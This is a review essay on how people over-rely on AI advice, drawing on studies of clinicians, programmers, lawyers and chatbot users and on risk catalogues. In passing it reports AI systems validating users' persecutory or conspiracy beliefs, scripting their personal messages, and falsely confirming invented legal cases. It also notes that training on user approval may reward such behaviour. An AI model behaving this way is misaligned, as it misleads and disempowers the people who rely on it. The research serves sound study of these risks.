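Schemmer and colleagues calculate two figures from the disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the user corrects after seeing right advice, here 16/20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the user keeps after seeing wrong advice, here 6/10, or 60%. Over-reliance in this narrower sense is the other 4/10, or 40%. This is well below the original 70% because it excludes ten of the 14 wrong answers, which were mistakes that the user and the AI shared.

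They leave out such cases because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that talks someone out of a right answer and one that merely fails to help. Both reasons are sound for an experiment on persuasion, but dropping the ten shared errors would be a mistake in a risk analysis, because a nurse who half-remembers a wrong dose might have looked it up if the chatbot had not confirmed it.

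Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The user in the example meets this definition, scoring 82 together against 70 and 80 alone, even though they accept most of the AI's errors. Raees and Papangelis report another scheme, which describes a user who rightly switches to the AI's answer as showing "beneficial over-reliance".

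### Following too often, or on the wrong occasions

Even with a first answer on record, the usual definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Another user might accept 72 of the AI's 80 right answers and 18 of its 20 wrong ones, and score 74. Accepting every answer would have scored 80, which suggests the user relied on the AI too little. But 18 of the user's 26 mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, which suggests the user relied on it too much.

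*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from whether they follow it on the right occasions. It looks only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compares the person with an ideally rational one who has the same information and chooses between the same two answers.

In the table, the user and the AI disagree on 30 questions, and the user follows the AI on 20 of them (16 rightly and 4 wrongly). Suppose the questions contain enough information to show who is right each time. A rational person would follow the AI on the 20 disagreements where it is right, keep their own answer on the other 10, and score 90. They would miss the remaining ten points because both answers are wrong on those questions. The user also follows the AI 20 times, so the whole eight-point gap comes from misjudging when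 to follow it. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss, is zero.

By this measure the user does not over-rely at all, even though they accepted 70% of the AI's errors. The 70% describes how much protection the user provides against the AI's mistakes, while Guo's measure helps to find the remedy. A general warning to trust the AI less would make this user reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. Marking the doubtful answers would help more. Guo and colleagues found much the same when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with questions from a law school admission test. Participants had followed the AI somewhat too often, but this did little harm compared with their difficulty in telling its good answers from its bad ones.

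The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is different. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treat the outcomes in the data as if a rational person could have known them, which sets the standard too high. They report that a more cautious estimate supported their conclusions. Their method has the advantage of measuring losses in payoffs, so an analyst can give a poisoning more weight than a delay.

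All these measures apply to a single answer that someone accepts or rejects, but people rarely use chatbots that way. A nurse may ask five follow-up questions, accept the choice of drug, and change the dose. For numerical advice, researchers can measure how far someone moves toward the advised number. A nurse who first thought of 500 mg, was advised 900 mg, and settled on 800 mg has moved three-quarters of the way. For longer exchanges, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing a user's draft with the final text, recording which sources the user opens, and planting errors to see who catches them.

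### Dependence, lost skills and disempowerment

Over-reliance concerns particular decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting habit of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A nurse who uses a reliable dose calculator on every shift may become dependent on it without ever acting on a wrong figure, and someone can over-rely on a chatbot the first time they use it.

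Dependence can lead to deskilling, or loss of ability. Being slower at mental arithmetic matters little if the calculator is dependable. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about language models because they are less reliable than calculators and people use them for reasoning and judgement, the same skills people need to check the models. A nurse who has lost the sense of what a normal dose looks like is less likely to notice a wrong one. Emotional attachment is a separate matter. A lonely user may be strongly attached to a chatbot but never take its advice, though attachment could make the advice harder to refuse.

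"Situational disempowerment" overlaps more with over-reliance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment for them that does not express what they think.

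If the person believes the claim about scrubland and writes in support of the development, they are disempowered and have over-relied. If they believe it but do nothing, they are still disempowered on this definition but have not over-relied, because over-reliance requires acting on the belief. The pressure on their values might not involve any false statement. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from deskilling, since a sailor who has GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

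Their category "reliance and dependency" is closer to dependence, because it covers users who struggle to function without the AI. They treat this and attachment as factors that may make disempowerment more likely. They usually cannot see what the user believed or did after a conversation, so they mostly measure the potential for disempowerment in it, and their figures are not rates of over-reliance.

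### Hard cases

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to translate a sign. The chatbot makes a serious mistake in one such translation in a thousand, reprinting the sign would cost £100, and a professional check would cost £20. The check is worth paying for only if

P(answer wrong) × P(check catches the error) × loss from the error > cost of the check

Even a perfect check would save the shopkeeper only 10p on average, so the shopkeeper sensibly skips it. The sign then turns out to be wrong. Acting on wrong output is over-reliance by the definition, but it seems harsh to call the shopkeeper's decision a mistake.

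Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this way of judging "outcome-graded" and object that it depends on luck. If an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, following it counts as appropriate for the borrower who repays and inappropriate for the one who defaults. They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, in which a person should follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it fails.

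Their argument is convincing for judging a person's decision. The outcome-graded rate is still useful for counting, because a researcher with an answer key can calculate it without guessing what each user should have expected. It measures the share of wrong answers that users accepted, but not how many users were careless. It also leaves out careless users who were lucky, such as a nurse who gives an unchecked dose that happens to be right, even though a hospital would want to know about that nurse before the next wrong answer.

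The shopkeeper spends the time on checking and also bears the harm from a mistake. On the ward, the nurse saves two minutes by not checking, but the patient bears the harm. Skipping the check can therefore seem reasonable to the nurse even when the likely harm to the patient outweighs the time saved.

Over-reliance is harder to identify when the advice concerns values, because there may be no correct answer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. If it gets the fees wrong and she acts on that figure, she has over-relied in the ordinary sense. But nobody can mark the recommendation as right or wrong, so neither rate applies to it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by outcome, so that a user over-relies if they rely on the model and do not get the result they wanted. Over-reliance can then be measured, though perhaps only weeks later, but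 the measurement again depends partly on luck, since the father might be unhappy in any home or at his daughter's house.

The other part of the definition, delegating a task the AI should not be given, fits this case better. The daughter still makes the decision if she uses the chatbot to think through her reasons, but she has arguably delegated too much if she lets it decide and later feels that the choice was never hers. Sharma and colleagues look for similar signs, including users who regretted sending messages an AI had written for them and said "it wasn't me". Regret is imperfect evidence, because people also regret good decisions, and some never return to the chatbot to mention their regret.

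Some AI agents act too quickly for people to accept or reject each decision. An agent that protects a hospital's network may have to block a suspicious connection within milliseconds, so the decision that matters is the earlier one to switch it on. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical, and the hospital has to decide how much supervision to give up. It might limit what the agent can block and have staff examine a sample of its decisions the next morning. Checking is sometimes much easier than doing the work. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze, where anyone can follow a marked path to see whether it reaches the exit. But a check the next morning is too late if the agent has cut off a patient monitor overnight.

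Ibrahim and colleagues also describe over-reliance more broadly, as relying on models beyond their "warranted capabilities". Tests can provide part of the warrant, for instance by showing that the agent wrongly blocks one connection in 10,000. Whether that rate is good enough also depends on what a wrongly blocked connection would do to patients, how many attacks would succeed without the agent, and what it would cost to employ people instead. A hospital whose nurses can take over from a failed monitor might reasonably accept an error rate that a hospital without enough staff should refuse. A hospital that switches the agent on with no idea of its error rate is delegating without a warrant, even if nothing goes wrong for a year.

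## Evidence that users act on wrong AI output

In experiments, people often follow wrong AI advice, even when they are free to ignore it. How often they do so in ordinary life is less clear, because most researchers plant the errors themselves and few can see what people do after a real conversation with a chatbot.

### Film questions with wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model usually made up an answer. After the first experiment, they showed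 participants saved answers from the model instead of running it live.

The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | People | No AI | With AI | No AI, paid | With AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
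| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the AI summaries now shown above search results. The effect was about as large as when people had to ask for the answer.

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Without payment, they were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone. With AI, average confidence also rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in experiment 2, the only one that measured it.

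In experiment 3, a financial stake reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% that paid participants reached without AI. On these figures, a paid participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would lose nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this.

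The stakes were low, and all the questions were of one kind. The researchers also did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere. More capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered some of the same questions correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest ones.

These experiments measure susceptibility, or the over-reliance rate, which is how often people accept the AI's answer when it is wrong. How often people accept wrong answers in everyday use also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in these experiments it was nearly always wrong. If a model were wrong on 2% of the questions people ask, and they accepted 80% of its errors, they would accept a wrong answer 1.6% of the time. The over-reliance rate may also be different for everyday questions. Few people remember the colour of a cartoon turtle, so they have little knowledge to check the AI's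 answer against. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right.

### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that rated and summarised them without showing them to a person. The most common severe problem was the risk of giving the user a distorted picture of reality, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical work.

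In some of the flagged conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

But these are rates of potential disempowerment. Suppose Claude agrees with a man that his neighbours are spying on him. He might then confront them, or his sister might talk him out of it, and the conversation would look the same either way. Sharma and colleagues did find people who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, but such evidence appears only when a user returns and mentions what happened.

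The rates could also leave out a lot of over-reliance. If a nurse asks for a dose, gets a wrong one and says thank you, the transcript looks normal. A rating system designed to detect distorted beliefs and surrendered judgement would probably miss it, especially if the rater did not know the right dose either. The one-in-a-thousand figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on harm from wrong answers.

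In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Users who rate an answer on the spot can't know how it will turn out, and some may like being told what to do. Developers who train models on such ratings could therefore end up rewarding the behaviour. The share of flagged conversations in this set also appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

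### Doctors and nurses given wrong advice

Medical trials use more realistic tasks, and many assign clinicians at random to good or bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

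Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the diagnostic reasoning gap on the other three would be about 28 points.

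The trial report attributes this gap to automation bias, but part of it may come from a lack of good advice. The comparison group had good advice, so a doctor in the other group who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from following bad advice and how much from lacking good advice.

A later trial avoids this problem by giving everyone the same errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, asked 72 doctors to assess six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again deliberately wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. This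 suggests that the others accepted some errors they could have caught, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

Less of this research has involved nurses. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been correct. They reported trusting the wrong recommendations less, though.

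This was a pilot study, and the researchers did not check participants' licences. Nurses also don't usually diagnose patients from a paragraph of text, so the participants may have had little basis for disagreeing. Still, the study is one of the few direct measurements of how often nurses follow a wrong recommendation.

### When the AI makes its own mistakes

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an AI's real errors instead of planted ones, which may be easier or harder to spot. They built an assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and 46 physicians working in dermatology used it to reconsider 736 answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

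In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). This is over-reliance in the narrow sense used by Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only disagreements. The citations seemed to matter a great deal. Doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did.

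The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Doctors who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that links to sources will solve the problem, because these doctors looked at the sources and some came away more convinced of an error.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without help from a specialised image model. The model was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 readings done with AI. Twelve readings (about one in 440) were counted as harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

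Choudhury's participants, by comparison, accepted a wrong recommendation in 374 of 1,428 decisions, or about one in four. Most of the difference arises because the researchers made the AI in the nurses' study wrong 23 times as often as the lung model. The rest comes from the users. The nurses accepted half of the AI's errors, while the 12 harmful readings in the lung trial amount to a tenth of that model's errors. This comparison is rough because the lung trial's strict definition of harm probably excludes mistakes that the pathologists would have made anyway. The pathologists were also doing work they had trained for, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

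### Programmers and code reviewers

The first experiments on AI-written code had conflicting results. In 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people programming tasks related to security. Participants with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In the same year, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues at New York University asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. Both studies used assistants that are long obsolete, and the difference in tasks may explain much of the conflict.

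Researchers have recently paid more attention to code review, in which a colleague checks a proposed change before it is added to the shared code. A reviewer who approves a faulty AI-written change is over-relying on AI, as is a nurse who gives a wrong dose that an AI recommended.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average changes per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

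The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share covered by automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly.

This is good evidence that the company did not start shipping a lot of obviously broken code, because people would have had to undo changes that failed immediately. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that removing the change is better than repairing it. Undiscovered security holes do not lead to reverts, and neither does code that works but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-authored change and found no sign of a surge, though they lacked the data to link a fix to the code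 it repaired.

The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes falls. By the researchers' estimates, reverts per developer at the company rose about 1.4-fold by the end of the study, while all changes rose 1.8-fold. Whether the increase in reverts is acceptable depends on how much harm each fault did before somebody caught it, which the study did not measure.

Less review also doesn't prove that people trusted AI-written code too much, since reviewers had about twice as many changes to handle and may have been overwhelmed. When He and colleagues compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for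 AI-written code than for human-written code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few very active contributors caused the difference, and that most reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently.

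### Whether people check less as AI gets better

One explanation for over-reliance is that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. This idea comes from older research on automation. If it is correct, improving a model will make its remaining errors more dangerous.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every reader saw ten correct suggestions first, so finding out whether this made them less careful would have required another group whose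 AI made mistakes from the beginning.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the AI's track record. Participants answered tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. Before the final question, the chatbot had argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

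The reliable chatbot was more persuasive than the unreliable one only when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded people 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes. This differs from the usual account, in which trust builds through good experience. A better model might keep its users' trust because they see fewer mistakes. Five conversations are too few to show what happens after a year of daily use, and many participants were students who had nothing at stake.

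Another study suggests that people often trust AI too little. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, and could change their answers. Across 2,199 answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers who used GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but the model alone would have scored 88.4%.

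Kong and colleagues estimate how much weight people gave the AI by expressing confidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In simplified form, for a question with two possible answers, a worker combines the two sources like this:

combined log-odds = own log-odds + trust × AI's log-odds

Trust would be 1 for an ideally rational worker whose evidence did not overlap with the AI's, but the estimate for real workers was 0.285. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on a type of question, and its answer differs from the worker's. With trust at 0.285, the worker keeps their own answer whenever they are more than about 65% sure of it, whereas a worker with trust of 1 would need to be more than 90% sure.

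This helps reconcile the ChatBench results with those from the film questions. Even someone who heavily discounts the AI will follow it when they have almost no idea themselves, as most people did with the turtle. Someone who has already worked out an answer and written it down has more to weigh against the AI's answer. The same person can therefore over-rely on AI for unfamiliar questions and under-rely on it for familiar ones.

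The workers also behaved nearly the same way with both models, although GPT-4o was clearly better. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people without feedback do not adjust to a chatbot's accuracy. It gives little support to the idea that people check a better model less.

Kong and colleagues also consider what happens when people and AI draw on the same evidence. If a nurse half-remembers a dose from an outdated textbook, and a chatbot learned it from the same book, their agreement is very weak evidence that the dose is right. A nurse who treats it as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice. In the researchers' model, people who completely ignore such overlap can do worse with a weak AI than on their own, but only if the share of the AI's evidence that they already have exceeds 1 − trust/2. That threshold is about 86% at the measured level of trust. The estimated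 overlap for these workers was far lower, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

Better AI systems would usually reduce the number of errors that users accept, even if people checked them less. If an AI is wrong on 20% of questions and users accept half of its errors, they accept a wrong answer on 10% of questions. If the error rate falls to 2% and users accept 90% of errors, they accept a wrong answer on 1.8%. The total harm could still grow if the improvement led people to use AI far more often or for more dangerous decisions. For example, a hospital might let a chatbot suggest doses because it had done well with appointment letters.

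### Invented cases in court filings

Some of the best-documented examples of over-reliance involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited nonexistent cases ChatGPT had generated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

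Many others have since made the same mistake, including people who represent themselves in court. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly false citations. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since.

The legal system is unusually good at catching citations to cases that don't exist. Anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation in a minute or two. The opposing lawyers have every reason to look, and the judge often describes what happened in a public decision. Hardly any of this applies to the nurse's wrong dose. No opposing side is paid to check the figure, and because the patient was already ill, the staff may blame the infection if the patient gets worse.

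Charlotin's count is therefore a poor guide to whether over-reliance is more common among lawyers than among nurses or programmers. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before a judge commented on them. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. It could also rise because more lawyers use AI or because courts have become more suspicious. Still, each lawyer in the database could have avoided a public reprimand by looking up a few citations, which is much easier than the checks most AI users face.

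## How researchers, developers and companies divide their attention

Attention is hard to measure directly, so researchers have counted what people write about AI risks and asked experts what worries them. In most of these counts, over-reliance gets less attention than malicious use. Over-reliance is not necessarily neglected, because malicious use may also do more harm. One comparison suggests that researchers neglect malicious use instead.

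### Model cards, lists of risks and news reports

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks developers describe, the risks researchers describe and the harms that have occurred. They took the developers' risks from model cards, which are published alongside models to describe their purpose and limits. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 of these cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models. The researchers' risks came from the AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms came from the AI Incident Database, which is built from news reports and held 869 incidents in January 2025.

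They sorted all three collections under the Repository's seven subject headings, three of which are shown in the table. The heading for over-reliance also covers loss of agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI.

| Subject | Developers' risk mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
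| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |

The figures in the developers' column come from a small share of the model cards. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and developers had left the template blank in 52,983 of those. Just 9,668 cards described any risks, with 37,401 mentions in total. Many developers had copied their text from another card, and Rao and colleagues counted every copy in this comparison. Without the duplicates, over-reliance and loss of agency still made up less than 2% of risks, and malicious use about 4%.

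Many entries are also vague. One is simply "makes mistakes", which describes the model's part in over-reliance but not the user's, so a classifier would probably label it a system failure. Other cards do cover the user's part, for instance by warning against relying on a model alone for urgent medical decisions.

The language model GPT-4o extracted and sorted the risks developers mentioned. It agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50, and a later manual review of the catalogue found less than 1% of it misclassified. But 0.6% of the mentions is only about 220, so a small error rate among the other mentions could change that percentage noticeably.

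The researchers' column has a different weakness. A framework is a list of risks, usually meant to be complete. One framework may split over-reliance into six entries while another covers all fraud in one, and an entry may represent thousands of studies or none. The column therefore shows how researchers draw up lists, which may differ from how they spend their time. It is also based on an early edition of the Repository, which Slattery and colleagues have since nearly doubled in size.

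### Malicious use as the under-studied risk

Over-reliance and loss of agency receive 7% of researchers' attention but account for 2% of recorded incidents. Malicious use receives 17% of their attention and accounts for 22% of incidents. If recorded incidents are a fair guide to harm, researchers give too much attention to over-reliance and loss of agency and too little to malicious use, while developers write too little about both, with a larger shortfall for malicious use.

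Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. They do not object to research on over-reliance, which they see as a possible early sign of wider problems, such as new types of mistakes at work. These figures are evidence against the claim that the field studies attackers at the expense of ordinary users.

Most of the malicious incidents involve either fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (15% of all incidents) or disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence (7%). Very few involve cyberattacks or weapons. This result supports more work on fraud, but it is almost no help in judging whether work on biological weapons is excessive, because that work aims to prevent a disaster that has not yet happened.

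The comparison also assumes that both kinds of harm are equally likely to get into the database. If they are not, the recorded ratio needs correcting:

actual ratio = recorded ratio × (share of over-reliance harms recorded ÷ share of malicious harms recorded)

The database has 11 malicious incidents for each one classed as over-reliance and loss of agency (22% ÷ 2%), while the researchers' lists have about 2.4 malicious risks for each over-reliance risk (17% ÷ 7%). This gap would be fully explained if malicious harms were about 4.5 times as likely to be recorded as over-reliance harms. If the difference in recording is larger than that, over-reliance, rather than malicious use, is the subject that researchers give too little attention.

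A difference of that size is plausible. In one of the malicious incidents, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Victims of such fraud usually notice that their money is gone and have good reason to complain, and the fake video gives journalists something to show. A nurse's wrong dose reaches the news only if someone notices it, traces it to the chatbot and tells a reporter, and the hospital has reasons to keep quiet. Someone who gets a slightly wrong answer about their taxes may never find out.

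But many frauds also go unrecorded, because some victims are too ashamed to report them and a scam letter written by a model may look no different from one written by a person. The database also counts every incident equally, so a fraud with one victim counts as much as a faulty system that affects thousands. Without an estimate of how many cases of each kind go unrecorded, the figures cannot show which kind researchers neglect.

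### One label or a yes-or-no question

Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 incidents from the same database for over-reliance, which they defined for this purpose as people relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Three language models labelled each incident separately, and an incident counted only if all three labelled it as over-reliance. One of the researchers then checked the models' labels.

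They found that the yearly number of incidents involving over-reliance rose as AI spread, and that such incidents made up a sustained share of all reports over the past decade. This gives a rather different impression from Rao's 2%, mainly because the methods differ. Rao and colleagues gave each incident the one heading that fitted best out of seven, so they did not count an incident under over-reliance if another heading fitted better. The yes-or-no version counts every incident that involves over-reliance.

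Three invented cases show how over-reliance can disappear when each incident gets one label:

- A car's driver-assistance system fails to see a lorry while the driver is looking at a phone. The best single label is probably a system failure.
- Police arrest the wrong man because they trusted a face-recognition match. If the system makes more mistakes with people of his ethnic group, the label is likely to be discrimination.
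- A lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot made up. That could easily go under misinformation.

All three would probably count as over-reliance if the question were whether someone trusted an AI system without checking it enough. Suppose that in a database of 100 incidents, unchecked trust is the main problem in two and a contributing cause in ten more. Over-reliance would account for 2% of incidents if each got a single label for its main problem, but 12% if reviewers answered yes or no to whether unchecked trust played a part.

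The larger figure would still not be comparable with Rao's 22% for malicious use, because checking every incident for malice would also reveal more cases, such as a criminal who exploited a security flaw in an incident filed under privacy. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to check every incident for both malice and over-reliance, and count it under both headings if both were present. For example, the attack through invented package names involves both a criminal and a trusting programmer.

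The word "adequate" is also hard to apply. In every incident in the database, something went wrong or nearly did, so any checking can easily look inadequate in hindsight. News reports may also include little about what the user did before acting. Requiring three models to agree should remove some doubtful cases, but all three may have the same hindsight bias.

### What experts worry about

Incident counts cover only past events, so they are a poor guide to new or rare dangers. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about the five years to September 2030. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own.

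Respondents chose the three AI risks that concerned them most from the Repository's 24 narrower headings. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and over-reliance came eighth. When experts estimated how much harm each risk would do, weapons and cyberattacks were again at or near the top, but over-reliance fell to 20th.

For the second ranking, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The full scale covers ten areas, including privacy, infrastructure and democratic norms. The table shows two of the ten.

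| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

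The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion appeared when the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe after a pilot test. The severity score is an average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities:

severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, gives an example in which the five probabilities are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the score is 2.55. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49.

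This average can be the same for risks with very different expected harms, because each step up the scale can multiply the harm a hundredfold or more. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people scores 3. A risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of more than a million deaths also scores 3, although its expected death toll is at least 10,000 times higher. It also takes little harm to exceed the lowest level, "negligible". One expert pointed out that a single court case with a hallucinated brief could easily cost $10,000, which is already above that level.

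The experts estimated a 21.0% probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 12%. Even then, they gave each of the 24 risks, including over-reliance, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

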